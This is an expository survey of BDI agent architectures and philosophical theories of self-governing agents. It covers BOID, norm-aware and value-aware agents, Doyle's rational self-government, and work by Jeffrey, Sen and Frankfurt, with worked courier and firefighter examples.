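Some parts of the order are better candidates for standards of rationality than others. Putting beliefs first rules out wishful thinking, which is irrational on almost any view. Putting intentions before desires gives an agent the stability that Bratman wanted, which Broersen and colleagues say is the purpose of intentions. Whether obligations come before desires seems more like a question of character or ethics, since an agent can be selfish without being irrational. But the designer settles all three questions in the same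 way, by choosing numbers for ρ.

The obligations themselves are about conduct. The examples concern visiting a mother-in-law, smoking in an office and paying for hotels. The agent can't inspect the order because its rules are about tickets and hotels, and the language they are written in has no way to refer to ρ. It can't change the order either, as the control loop shows:

```
set ρ
repeat
    E := calculate_extension(Observations, ρ)
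    plan(E)
    update(B, O, I, D)
until forever
```

The agent updates its four components on every pass, but the designer sets ρ once, before the loop begins.

Suppose someone gives the selfish agent a new obligation, to put its obligations before its desires. The agent can store this as one more rule and even add its conclusion to the extension. It will still book the better hotel, because the conclusion is just another sentence, with no connection to ρ. A new intention with the same content wouldn't change the booking either, unless it were something like what the computer scientist Jon Doyle calls a constitutive intention, which directly governs the agent's own mental structure.

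### From desires, obligations and norms to goals

Dignum and colleagues divide deliberation into two stages. The agent first weighs its desires, obligations and norms to form a consistent set of goals, then decides which goals to commit to and how to achieve them. Desires, obligations and norms each rank possible worlds. Worlds rank higher by desires when more desires are satisfied together, by obligations when punishments are lighter, and by norms when they are better for the society. A norm that p should hold when q does, written N(p | q), requires that worlds with both p and q are better for the society than worlds with q but not p, and that p holds in all the best worlds with q.

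The rankings are difficult to combine. In one example, a software agent with a budget of $50 has to buy one copy of a book but, through bad timing, ends up committed to three sellers.

| Seller | Price | Cost of not paying | Favoured by |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | A $10 cancellation fee | Obligations |
| eBay | $35 | Damage to its public reputation | Norms |
| El Cheapo, a book broker | $28 | Some trouble, and a bad name with El Cheapo alone | Desires |

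The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Doyle and Michael Wellman later showed that this also holds for rankings inside a single agent. Designers often drop Arrow's condition that no single ranking should always override the others, which results in a fixed order much like BOID's. A dutiful agent puts obligations first, a social agent puts norms first, and a hedonistic agent puts desires first.

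Dignum and colleagues would prefer something more flexible. They consider converting everything to a common scale, but fixed weights would ignore the situation, such as the fact that ten dollars matters less to someone with a higher income. They then suggest a majority rule, by which the agent adopts a goal that at least two of the three sources support. This doesn't help with the book, because each source supports a different seller. For such cases they fall back on a fixed order, or have the agent compare the consequences of each choice. In the story, luck resolves the conflict. Amazon waives its fee and the eBay seller turns out to have misdescribed the book, so the agent buys from El Cheapo without wronging either of them.

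Under one norm in this example, the agent should keep all its commitments if it can, and give priority to public ones if it can't. The agent therefore represents a standard for settling conflicts between its obligations. Dignum and colleagues write the part about keeping commitments as N(G(φ) | O(φ)), which means that an agent with an obligation to bring about φ should have φ as a goal, so the norm applies to the agent's goals as well as its conduct. They also remark that norms can be abstract enough to guide how an agent resolves conflicts between its other motives.

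But the norm is only one of three sources. A hedonistic agent could have the norm, understand that it favours eBay, and still pay El Cheapo. The fixed order or the majority rule determines whether the agent follows its norm about conflicts, and the agent has no norm about either. Dignum and colleagues also treat how strongly an agent commits to its goals, and how often it reconsiders them, as design characteristics.

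### Finding out which norms apply

The agents described so far start out with their norms. *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, describes n-BDI, an architecture in which the agent learns norms from others while it runs. The agent's mental states also come in degrees, from 0 to 1, because an agent with real sensors is rarely certain of anything.

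Their example is a firefighter in a burning building, under a norm to abandon a rescue that becomes too risky. Three experts rate the norm's importance for the firefighter at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, so it arrives at 0.64 rather than the plain average of 0.58. A score of 0 means that the expert considers the norm abolished. Accepting a norm here means storing it with a weight, whereas norm acceptance as the philosopher Allan Gibbard describes it involves much more, including being ready to avow the norm.

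The firefighter then decides whether to obey:

- It believes to degree 0.5 that the rescue is risky and is certain that it is acting as a firefighter, so the norm's relevance is 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
- It expects to survive with probability 0.5 if it leaves, and to save another victim with probability 0.25 if it stays. It cares equally about both.
- Its willingness to obey is the average value of the consequences of obeying, weighted by probability, minus the same average for disobeying. This gives 0.5/1.5 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.13.
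- This is above a compliance threshold of 0.05, so it forms a desire to leave, with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04. It drops its intention to continue and leaves.

The importance of the norm affects how strong the new desire is, but not whether the firefighter's willingness passes the threshold.

Criado and colleagues tested the architecture in a simulated building, a grid 3 to 10 squares wide with victims placed at random and a new fire starting at every step. They compared a firefighter that ignored the norm, one that left whenever more than 31% of the surrounding squares were on fire, and three n-BDI firefighters. The empathetic one valued its own life and the victims' lives equally, the coward valued its own life twice as much as theirs, and the brave one valued their lives twice as much as its own. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of grid size, door size and number of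 victims, and measured success by combining the victims' survival with the firefighter's.

| Firefighter | Victims saved | Firefighter survives | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed risk limit | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| n-BDI, empathetic | 87.83% | 76.80% | 66.76% |
| n-BDI, coward | 84.22% | 79.80% | 66.17% |
| n-BDI, brave | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

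The empathetic firefighter did 3.6 percentage points better than the one with a fixed limit. Criado and colleagues credit its explicit and flexible reasoning about norms, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning, because the n-BDI firefighters also used more information. The firefighter with a fixed limit considered only the flames around it, while the n-BDI firefighters also considered their distance from the door and the nearest victims, and whether they were already carrying someone. A fixed rule that used the same distances might have done just as well.

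Criado and colleagues criticise BOID because its designer programs a static order in advance, so the agent can't decide about a norm in the light of its circumstances. The n-BDI firefighter can, since it may obey a norm in one room and break it in the next, but it always decides by the same formula and threshold. Criado and colleagues chose the experiment's threshold, 0.08, by simulating different values and keeping the one that worked best. The firefighter has learned a norm about leaving buildings, but it has no belief about the threshold, just as the courier had no belief about its ten-minute rule until its designer gave it one.

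Criado and colleagues set aside conflicts between norms, but *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model* (Tufiş and Ganascia, 2014) focuses on them. Its agent receives a norm as a message while observing its surroundings, and stores the norm without yet adopting it. The agent then checks whether it has a plan that would satisfy the norm without clashing with its other norms or its current intentions. If there is a clash, it compares the sets of actions it could carry out together and avoids the set with the worst consequences. If the agent adopts the norm, its desires change first, and its intentions are affected only on later passes through the cycle.

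They illustrate this with a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A household robot has a design rule against loving the baby in its care. The baby won't eat without affection, and its mother orders the robot to love it. The robot breaks its design rule because it believes that withholding love has worse consequences than healing the child. The robot has this belief from the start, so the example shows how the method works but doesn't test how well.

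Still, this robot represents more of its own standard than the firefighter does, because its ranking of harms is a belief that it can revise. But it would continue to avoid the worst consequence even if it came to think that it should sometimes risk a bad outcome for a very good one, because the rule it follows is not one of its beliefs.

### Fewer basic states, or the same three

Some researchers have gone the other way and reduced the number of basic states. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, object that a BDI agent's desires and intentions are fixed in advance and only checked for consistency afterwards. They derive both from a ranking of acceptable outcomes. On Saturdays Alice would most like to visit John, failing that her parents, and failing that to watch a film at home:

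saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch film

All three outcomes are Alice's desires, and the best of them is her goal. Her intention is the best outcome that her beliefs allow. If John is away, she still has the goal of visiting him but intends to visit her parents. A social intention is the best outcome that also breaks no norm. If John is at home but the law forbids visitors, her social intention is to visit her parents. Governatori and colleagues prove that an agent can compute all these attitudes in time proportional to the size of its set of rules.

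This explains where intentions come from better than BOID does, since Alice's intention changes with her beliefs without anyone adding a new intention. But Alice ranks only ways to spend a Saturday. She can't rank the principles that beliefs override preferences and that a social agent then discards whatever is forbidden, because those are part of the logic.

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology intended to standardise the vocabulary of BDI agents. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, which lets different programs share data. This one has 22 classes and 71 relations. Its only mental states are the original three, beliefs, desires and intentions, and none of the classes in its overview is a norm, a value, an emotion or a standard.

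The ontology adds a record of reasoning, with one class for mental processes, which can generate, modify or suppress mental states, and another for justifications, which link a state to the evidence or rationale behind it. A courier that used it could record that it intends to take the river road because it believed the hill road was closed. That would help with the problem of the useless booking, where the courier kept an intention after the reason for it had gone. But a justification here is what a state was based on, and the courier would have nowhere to record what makes something a good basis. The ontology also treats mental states as being about an agent's surroundings, which leaves no obvious place for a belief about how to reason.

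Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether the ontology helps GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, notice contradictions. In two of nine tests, giving the model the ontology led it to find inconsistencies it had otherwise missed. The ontology made no difference in the other seven. One of the extra findings was that a person can't buy water filters while at work, which is doubtful because people can shop online.

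### Values and the choice of plans

Values are more general than norms. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues describe them as broad drivers of behaviour, such as social good or openness to change. They use values in their 2026 method for adding norms to agents written in Jason, a widely used BDI programming language. According to their review, no earlier approach let an agent add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, knowingly break a norm, and choose a different plan because of a norm, all without changing the language.

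Their agent has to get to work by walking, driving, sharing a ride or taking public transport, and passengers on public transport must have a ticket or pay a fine. The developer turns this norm into a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing if the norm doesn't apply. Each plan has a description of what is good or bad about it, called a valuing, such as "fast, medium cost". The agent then picks a plan that is best in the following sense, where p and p′ are plans for the same goal:

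best(p) ≡ ¬∃p′: pref(val(p′), val(p))

The agent doesn't prefer any other plan's valuing. In the example, it prefers faster plans and, among equally fast ones, cheaper plans. Its values change how it applies these preferences. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable plan as one step faster than it is. If it values spending on the public good, it discounts the price of a ticket.

An agent that owns a car and doesn't value sustainability drives. One that values sustainability takes public transport, and whether it buys a ticket depends on how it weighs public spending. The ticket costs 1 and the expected cost of a fine is 1.5. An agent that counts public spending at half its cost buys the ticket, while one that counts it at double travels without a ticket, knowing that it may be fined. Winikoff and colleagues have shown that the method works on this small example, but they haven't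 yet tried it on a large system or measured how much it slows an agent down.

Dignum and colleagues mention emotions as another possible extension, and warn that adding them without a theory would probably be ad hoc. If the courier had something like fear, it might stop to reconsider its route more readily. The fear would change its threshold for reconsidering, but the courier still wouldn't have any view about where that threshold should be.

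Values in the Jason agent come closer to being a standard that the agent represents. They affect how the agent compares its plans and aren't about any particular action. The agent also has preferences, stored as rules for deriving beliefs, and beliefs about which plans it has and when they apply. It can therefore infer that it prefers one plan's valuing to another's, whereas a BOID agent cannot express that its obligations come first.

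The agent could even change part of this standard. Whether it values sustainability is one of its beliefs, and a plan in Jason can modify beliefs. A developer could write a plan that removes this belief after public transport has made the agent late five times, and from the next morning the agent would drive. But the developer would have decided in advance that five late arrivals are a good reason to stop caring about sustainability. The agent couldn't judge that for itself, because it has preferences only between ways of getting to work, not between valuing sustainability and not valuing it.

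## How can an agent prefer one whole state of itself to another?

To compare valuing sustainability with not valuing it, an agent needs preferences about its own states of mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes an agent that has them. Doyle starts by observing that people choose how to think as well as what to do. For example, many people read about films partly to find out whether the people they identify with like a film, and so whether they should like it too. Doyle's agent chooses changes to its beliefs, desires and intentions rationally, the same way it chooses actions, by how good it expects the results to be.

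### A mind as a set of attitudes

Doyle collects every attitude that the agent could have into one set, D. At any moment the agent has some of these attitudes and lacks the others, so its total state S is a subset of D:

S ⊆ D

With three possible attitudes there are up to eight total states, and with twenty there are over a million. Some sets of attitudes may be impossible, for instance because the agent's makeup prevents it from having two openly contradictory beliefs. The agent's history is a sequence of total states, and its reasoning consists of moves from one state to the next.

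Every attitude in D is a belief, a desire or an intention, and each of these has an absolute and a relative version. An absolute attitude is about a single proposition, while a relative attitude compares propositions:

| Kind | Absolute version | Relative version |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The bridge is open | Likelihood: the bridge is more likely to be open than closed |
| Desire | The parcel arrives | Preference: an early arrival is better than a late one |
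| Intention | Charge the battery | Priority: charge the battery before driving to the clinic |

The agent acts to carry out an absolute intention, not a preference. It satisfies or frustrates its preferences by how it chooses among actions.

Doyle treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds. Each world is a pair (S, E), where S is a total state of the agent and E is a state of its environment. "The bridge is open" is the set of all worlds in which E includes an open bridge, whatever the agent believes. "The courier believes that the bridge is open" is the set of all worlds in which S includes that belief, whether or not the bridge is open.

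A preference puts propositions in order. If P ≲ Q means that Q is at least as good as P, the order must meet two conditions:

- It is reflexive: P ≲ P.
- It is transitive: if P ≲ Q and Q ≲ R, then P ≲ R.

Two propositions are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. The order doesn't have to compare every pair of propositions. Doyle's example, a preference for sun over rain, compares only those two, apart from comparing each proposition with itself. An agent with several preferences combines them into one order. Its preferences are inconsistent if that order makes two propositions equally good and also makes one strictly better than the other.

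### Why the agent can rank its own states

Because every world includes a state of the agent, the agent can prefer one state of its own mind to another in the same formal sense that it can prefer sun to rain. The proposition that it is in total state S is the set of all worlds that have S as their first member. The agent prefers being in S to being in another state, S′, if it ranks this proposition above the proposition that it is in S′.

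Philosophers usually take preferences to be about states of the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and most theories assume that the alternatives exclude one another. An agent's total states meet that assumption because the agent is in exactly one of them at a time.

A preference over total states can be about states that contain it, much as a sentence in a book can be about the book. Doyle avoids circularity by treating attitudes as basic elements and using a separate function, π, to assign each preference its order.

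It also helps that preferences are relative attitudes. A robot with three possible attitudes has eight possible states, too many for it to have a separate desire about each. But a single preference can rank all eight, because its content is an ordering of them.

Doyle's drive to work shows why an agent might prefer one state of mind to another. Each morning he packs his car and starts it without first checking that it works. Let b be the benefit of the car starting, c the cost of packing and starting it, k the much larger cost of a full check, and p the probability that it works. If he believes that it works and is wrong, he pays for both the packing and the check. The expected utilities are:

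- Believing: pb − c − (1 − p)k
- Doubting: pb − k

Believing is better whenever pk is greater than c. If the check takes 40 minutes, the packing takes 2 and the car works 95% of the time, pk is 38 minutes, so he should believe.

This calculation depends on both how likely the belief is to be true and how useful it is to have. Doyle argues that neither is enough alone. An agent that believed everything sufficiently probable would fill its mind with tautologies, which are certain but mostly worthless. One that believed everything sufficiently pleasant would be engaging in wishful thinking, which BOID prevents by putting beliefs before desires.

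Doyle may not come to believe anything new, though. The calculation only works if p stays at 0.95, so he could equally be described as acting on an assumption while remaining slightly unsure. Even so, the state in which he makes the assumption differs from the one in which he doesn't, and he has a reason to prefer the first.

### What an intended change leaves open

Suppose the courier intends to adopt a new belief, y. Doyle defines Γ as the set of next states that would carry out the current intention:

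Γ = {S′ : moving from S to S′ carries out the intention}

Γ contains every possible state that includes y. If the robot's makeup allows it, one of these is {y}, in which the robot has acquired the new belief and forgotten everything else. The intention doesn't rule this out, since it only concerns y. The agent therefore needs some way to determine the rest of its next state, which Doyle calls accommodation.

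Early planning programs such as STRIPS made the changes listed for an action and carried over everything else. This is a simple form of conservatism, the policy of keeping as much of the old state as possible. The simple form needs refining when a new belief contradicts old ones, because the agent then has to give something up. In general, a conservative agent has a measure of how close each state is to its present one and moves to one of the closest states in Γ.

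Doyle describes two such measures. Both look at the attitudes that the agent would add or remove:

- By inclusion, one change is smaller than another if everything it adds or removes is also added or removed by the other, which adds or removes something more besides.
- By number, one change is smaller than another if it adds or removes fewer attitudes in total.

Suppose the courier believes, from the clinic's records, that the clinic is on Mill Lane. It has also heard rumours from other robots that a flood has closed Mill Lane and that a film crew has closed it. A reliable camera now shows vans driving up to the clinic, and the courier intends to believe what the camera shows. It can make its beliefs consistent again by giving up either the address or both rumours.

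Giving up the address changes two attitudes, because the courier adds one belief and removes one. Giving up the rumours changes three, so forgetting the clinic's address is the smaller change by number. Set inclusion doesn't rank the two options, because neither set of changes contains the other. Doyle complains that such measures let an agent discard "eternal truths" as readily as rumours.

Doyle had built a belief revision program that measured closeness by inclusion. The preference for small changes was his own and didn't appear in the program. A designer could improve on this by giving the program a table with the value of every possible statement, but Doyle thinks it more natural for the agent to use its own preferences about what to believe. People trust Newton's laws more than a neighbour's gossip because of values they have developed or learned, and he wants an agent to revise its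 beliefs in the same way.

He calls this rational accommodation. The agent uses its preferences over total states to choose among the states that would carry out its intention. A courier that prefers states in which it trusts records over hearsay will keep the clinic's address and drop both rumours, even though this means giving up more beliefs.

Rational accommodation can still be conservative, since an agent may prefer small changes. Doyle's reason for preferring them is that the agent chose its intended changes because it expected them to make things better, but it didn't choose their side effects, so it should try not to lose anything valuable through them. However, it doesn't have to treat every loss as equally bad. The courier that kept a useless booking at the clinic's gate, because keeping it was closer to its old state, could instead prefer states with no pointless intentions.

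Doyle's definition assumes that the agent can rank all its possible states, but a general preference for records over hearsay doesn't produce such a ranking. For example, that preference doesn't determine whether it is better for the courier to keep the address and lose its battery log or to keep the log and lose the address. A robot with a million possible states would need a principle for deriving a full ranking from a few general preferences, and the definition doesn't provide one.

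### Present preferences or future ones

An agent's preferences among its total states can differ from one state to the next, so Doyle distinguishes two ways to choose. In predicted conservatism, the agent ranks the possible next states by its current preferences. In ratified conservatism, it considers the preferences it would have in each of those states, and a state is allowed only if the agent, once in it, would rank it at least as high as every alternative.

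Suppose the courier has to adopt one of two policies for reconsidering its route. Under the cautious policy, C, it compares routes after every traffic message. Under the bold policy, B, it does so only when the road ahead is blocked. Each policy would also change some of its other attitudes, so C and B will stand for the two total states that would result. The courier ranks them as follows:

| Courier's state | Rank of C | Rank of B |
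|---|---:|---:|
| Now | 10 | 6 |
| In C | 5 | 8 |
| In B | 4 | 9 |

Only the order within each row matters. The 9 in the last row doesn't mean the courier would like B more in B than in C, because the numbers come from different sets of preferences.

Predicted choice selects C, which the courier now ranks higher, perhaps because it is worried about missing better roads. Ratified choice selects B, because the courier would rank B above C in either state. In C, it would see how many minutes it spent comparing routes, and this would bother it more than it does now, so it would prefer B.

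A courier that uses predicted choice and can choose again at the next moment will adopt C, then switch to B and stay there, making one unnecessary change of policy. If it can't choose again until the end of the day, it will spend the day following a policy it would rather drop.

However, the courier's present ranking isn't necessarily a mistake. C is a whole state of mind, including the courier's preference for B in that state, so the courier could already have counted that against C. The ranking doesn't take into account that C would lead to B a moment later, because Doyle simplifies his propositions to describe single moments rather than histories.

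Ratified choice avoids the detour, but the courier has to adopt a policy that it now considers worse. Whether this is sensible depends on why its preferences would change, which ratified choice does not take into account. The courier has some reason to defer to its later ranking if it would learn in C how much time the comparisons really take, because that ranking would be better informed. It has no such reason if C would merely corrupt its clock and make every comparison seem slow.

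Doyle writes in his last chapter that conscious agents choosing how to develop have to ask whose values should guide the choice. He answers that they should use the values they have inherited or adopted. This fits predicted choice better than ratified choice, since an agent that uses ratified choice may be guided by values it doesn't have yet.

Doyle borrows "ratified" from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who discusses ratified decisions in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). For Jeffrey, a decision is ratifiable if the act would still look best given what the agent would believe after deciding on it. The agent's beliefs may change with the decision, but its basic desires stay the same. In Doyle's version, preferences may change too, so a state can fail to be ratified because the agent would come to value different things, even if it learned nothing new.

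Now suppose that each policy would make the courier value what that policy is good at. In C, it would care most about finding better roads and would score C 8 and B 5. In B, it would care most about not stopping and would still score B 9 and C 4. Each state now ratifies itself, so ratified choice allows either. The courier can't break the tie by comparing 9 with 8. It could fall back on its present preferences, which favour C, but this would be an additional rule. Whichever policy it adopts, it will have no reason to switch, so a small difference at the start could determine how it reasons from then on.

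Finally, suppose each policy would make the courier notice that policy's weakness. In C, it would mind the lost minutes and rate B at 8 and C at 5. In B, it would mind the missed roads and rate C at 9 and B at 4. In each state the courier would prefer the other, so neither state is ratified. If C and B are the only ways to carry out its intention, a courier that uses ratified choice can't carry it out.

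Predicted choice gives the courier an answer, but not a lasting one. Once the courier adopts C it prefers B, and once it adopts B it prefers C, so it keeps switching for as long as it is free to choose. A third policy might help if the courier would be satisfied after adopting it. Otherwise, the courier could commit to one policy for the day and refuse to reopen the question. This applies Bratman's argument for stable intentions to a policy for reasoning instead of a route. The courier stops wasting effort on switching, but has to keep a policy it would prefer to change.

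The three cases can be summarised as follows, with the courier's present ranking the same in each:

| Would the courier, once in a state, rank it highest? | Predicted choice | Ratified choice |
|---|---|---|
| In B but not in C | C, then B | B |
| In both | C, and it stays there | C or B |
| In neither | C, then B, then C, and so on | No allowed state |

The middle column assumes that the courier can choose again at every moment.

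### When preferences run out

The courier could at least rank C and B. Doyle points out that an agent's preferences and likelihoods are usually incomplete, so they fit many different utility functions and many different assignments of probability. He counts an action as rational only if no alternative has a higher expected utility under any of them. Put slightly more mildly than in his own formula, which lets the two sides of the comparison use different functions, an action a is rational if:

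EU(a, u, p) ≥ EU(a′, u, p) for every alternative a′, every utility function u that fits the agent's preferences, and every probability assignment p that fits its likelihoods.

Suppose the courier prefers arriving early to arriving late and an undamaged parcel to a damaged one, but has no preference between an early, damaged parcel and a late, undamaged one. The river road is fast and bumpy, so the parcel will arrive early and damaged. The hill road is slow and smooth, so the parcel will arrive late and undamaged. One utility function that fits the courier's preferences gives the river road 7 and the hill road 4, and another gives the river road 4 and the hill road 7. Each road does worse than the other under some function that fits, so neither choice is rational, even though the courier knows exactly what would happen on each road.

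Standard decision theory avoids this by assuming that preferences and likelihoods are complete. Doyle instead suggests that the agent may have to adopt temporary preferences and likelihoods in order to act, which he calls the "will to believe", after an essay by William James. The agent can put these in a self-image, an expanded set of attitudes that it acts on as if they were its own. The courier might decide, for today, that arriving on time matters more than keeping the box unscratched.

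This only moves the problem, because the courier now has to choose which temporary preference to adopt. It can choose rationally if it has preferences about its preferences, for instance if it would rather be an agent that cares about parcels. If it doesn't, it has no rational choice at this level either. A weaker definition of rationality would let it take either road, because neither is worse than the other under every function that fits its preferences.

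Doyle's rule for accommodation already works in this weaker way, allowing any next state as long as no alternative is strictly better. A courier with no preference between C and B may therefore adopt either one, but if it has no preference between the results of two roads, neither road is a rational choice.

As a result, a state with no preferences at all ratifies itself under the formula for ratified choice, because an agent in that state wouldn't rank any other state above it. Doyle's description in words is stricter. It requires the agent to rank its state at least as high as every other, which an agent without preferences doesn't do. The formula and the description agree only if the agent ranks every state. Doyle warns that an agent that questions its values could reach a state in which removing all of them is rational, and ratified choice wouldn't prevent this if defined by the formula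 alone.

### Orders over possible worlds

Logicians have also used orders to model BDI agents, but the worlds they order usually don't include the agent's mind. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) gives an agent two orders over possible worlds, one by plausibility and one by desirability. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds and desires whatever is true in all the most desirable ones.

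An operation called radical upgrade changes an order by moving every world in which a statement φ is true above every world in which it is false, and otherwise leaves the order the same. A radical upgrade of the desirability order can therefore represent the courier coming to desire φ. A companion paper, *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic* (Souza, Moreira and Vieira, 2019), shows how to translate between such models and agent programs with ranked beliefs and desires. After each change, the agent keeps as many of its adopted plans as still cohere with its new beliefs and desires.

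The logic has formulas for what the agent would believe and desire after an upgrade, which makes it useful for checking how a program will behave. But the agent can't prefer to have different desires. With G(φ) for "the agent desires φ", the formula for wanting to want φ is G(G(φ)). In this logic it adds nothing:

G(G(φ)) ↔ G(φ)

Whether the agent desires φ depends on the desirability order as a whole, so "the agent desires φ" is either true in every world of the model or false in every world. If the courier doesn't desire to be careful, the model has no world where it does, let alone a desirable one, so the courier can't want to desire to be careful. It also can't want to have an intention it lacks, because the model stores its adopted plans in a separate list outside the worlds.

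In Doyle's model, different worlds can contain different states of the agent. The courier desires to be careful in some worlds and not in others, so it can prefer the worlds in which it has that desire.

### Preferences among preferences

Jeffrey had already found a way to express such preferences. His *Preference among Preferences* opened the Journal of Philosophy's double issue *Preference and Probability* (1974). Jeffrey treats preference as a relation between propositions. That an agent prefers smoking to abstaining is itself a proposition, so the agent can rank it too. A reluctant smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but would rather prefer abstaining:

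- smoking ≻ abstaining
- (abstaining ≻ smoking) ≻ (smoking ≻ abstaining)

These two preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is between two things he could do and the second is between two preferences he could have.

It is less clear that they are rational together. People tend to act on their preferences, so the smoker can expect that preferring to smoke will lead him to smoke, which he ranks above abstaining. That seems to give him a reason to keep his preference. To want a different one, he must see something bad in the preference itself, such as the craving that comes with it. The health risks of smoking don't count, because he already considered them when he ranked smoking first.

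The courier's change of mind in C makes sense for a similar reason. It objects to the minutes it loses by having the cautious policy, not to the roads that the policy selects.

However, Jeffrey's second-order preferences compare only individual preferences. The smoker could prefer abstaining in many different states of mind, and his ranking doesn't settle which of them would be best, or whether he would still want to be in one that also made him irritable with his children. Propositions about preferences also don't describe how an agent gets from one state to another. Doyle's preferences compare total states, which include everything in the agent's mind, and accommodation uses these preferences to select the next state.

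Doyle also uses preferences about preferences within ordinary deliberation. His agent collects the options, likelihoods and preferences that seem relevant to a decision. If they conflict, it can use its preferences about preferences to discard some of them. For example, a courier that prefers both speed and smooth roads might prefer to follow its preference for smooth roads when carrying glass.

### Rankings of rankings

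The economist Amartya Sen came to a related idea by criticising how economists describe people. In his 1977 article *Rational Fools*, quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he observes that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent his welfare, sum up what he thinks should be done and describe what he does. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asks. He answers that someone who had no use for the distinctions between these things would be "a bit of a fool", however consistent his choices were.

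Sen proposed that people can have several preference orderings and rank those orderings. Someone might prefer driving to work over taking the bus when he considers his own convenience, but prefer the bus when he considers the city's air. He can rank the ordering based on clean air above the one based on convenience, even on a morning when he drives.

Economists usually infer preferences from choices, which is harder if a person has more than one preference ordering. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2024) looks for versions of the usual axiom of revealed preference that are compatible with Sen's criticism and apply to people who don't consistently maximise one utility function. This task differs from Doyle's because, even if an observer can infer a ranking of rankings from someone's choices, that doesn't show that the person represents such a ranking or could use it to change themselves.

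Sen's rankings also leave out beliefs and intentions. Two couriers might order routes the same way, but one might intend to keep its policy all day while the other reconsiders it at every junction. A ranking of orderings doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't determine which ordering a person will act on. The man who drives while ranking the environmental ordering higher may be weak-willed, or he may think the higher ordering doesn't apply on rainy mornings.

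### Second-order desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt was more interested in what makes someone a person than in ranking. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want it. In one of his examples, summarised in *Frankfurt's Theory*, a psychologist who treats addicts might want to feel the desire for a drug to understand her patients, without wanting that desire to make her take it. If she also wanted the desire to make her take the drug, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

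Frankfurt holds that a person must have second-order volitions, and he calls an agent that has none a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. For Doyle, by contrast, an agent acts wantonly when it acts directly on a desire without forming an intention, even if it has firm views about its own desires.

Frankfurt's distinction between wanting to have a desire and wanting to act on it matters for standards too. A designer might want the courier to have a bold policy in a simulation, to see what it is like, without wanting the policy to control deliveries. Doyle's agent could make this distinction only if its attitudes about the policy were separate from the attitudes that put the policy into effect. If it only ranked states by whether it "has" the bold policy, it would not distinguish having the policy from acting on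 it.

In Doyle's terms, second-order desires are absolute attitudes. An addict's desire to be rid of his craving doesn't express whether he would rather lose both the craving and his friends or keep both. It also doesn't settle what he should do if two of his second-order desires conflict. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are still only desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them special authority.

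Doyle cites Frankfurt's theory and describes attitudes towards one's own attitudes as central to rational self-government. Ratified choice can express part of Frankfurt's idea. An unwilling addict ranks his total state below one without the craving, so his state doesn't ratify itself. A willing addict's state may ratify itself, but this only shows that he approves of himself. It leaves open whether his approval justifies anything.

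Preferences over total states ignore how an agent reached a state, which matters when it revises a standard. Suppose one courier lowers its own reconsideration threshold for a good reason, while an engineer makes the same change to another courier. If the two end up with exactly the same attitudes, they are in the same total state, and neither can prefer having got there by its own reasoning. Doyle acknowledges that a proper treatment would make propositions sets of histories instead of sets of momentary worlds. An agent could then rank ways of changing its mind as well as the resulting states.

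## Can an agent's rules of thought be among its own intentions?

Doyle proposes that an agent's laws of thought are constitutive intentions, which are about the agent's own mental structure and which the agent always obeys at once. Preferring another state of mind doesn't put it into effect, so a courier that ranks the bold policy above the cautious one still has to become bold. An ordinary intention may not be enough either, since the single-minded courier could intend to be open-minded and carry on as before.

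Logic, which is the same for everyone, is the traditional candidate for the laws of thought. Doyle follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman in finding that it poorly describes what people do without effort. Most people find "if today is Tuesday, tomorrow is Wednesday" more obvious than most logical truths, though it isn't a logical truth itself. A person who repeats an obvious logical step often enough also reaches conclusions that aren't obvious. Doyle concludes that laws of thought, if there are any, are local. An agent adopts some of them itself and gets others from its culture. For example, people who presume that a stranger is innocent until proven guilty are following a rule about what to believe, which most of them got from their culture.

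### Three distinctions

Doyle classifies intentions in three ways. The examples here are the courier's:

| One kind | The other kind |
|---|---|
| Standing: in force until the agent abandons it ("keep the lid locked while driving") | Singular: finished once the agent has carried it out ("deliver this parcel") |
| Routine: the agent can carry it out directly, with a basic action or skill ("turn on the headlights") | Problematic: carrying it out takes thought ("find the clinic's new entrance") |
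| Constitutive: strictly about the agent's own mental structure ("believe what the camera shows") | Environmental: about the agent's surroundings or its relation to them ("reach the clinic by noon") |

A law of thought is a standing, routine, constitutive intention, which Doyle shortens to "constitutive intention". But an intention can be constitutive without being standing or routine. Pascal argued that believing in God is the better bet because it might bring an infinite reward. Someone who accepts the argument and resolves to believe has a constitutive intention, because it is about his own mind. It is singular rather than standing, and it isn't routine because he will have to work out how to carry it out.

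The requirement that laws be routine excludes many standards of rationality. "Have the best set of intentions available" is standing and constitutive, but Grant and colleagues proved that checking a similar condition can take an impractical amount of computation. An agent could aim at that standard, but it couldn't always obey it immediately.

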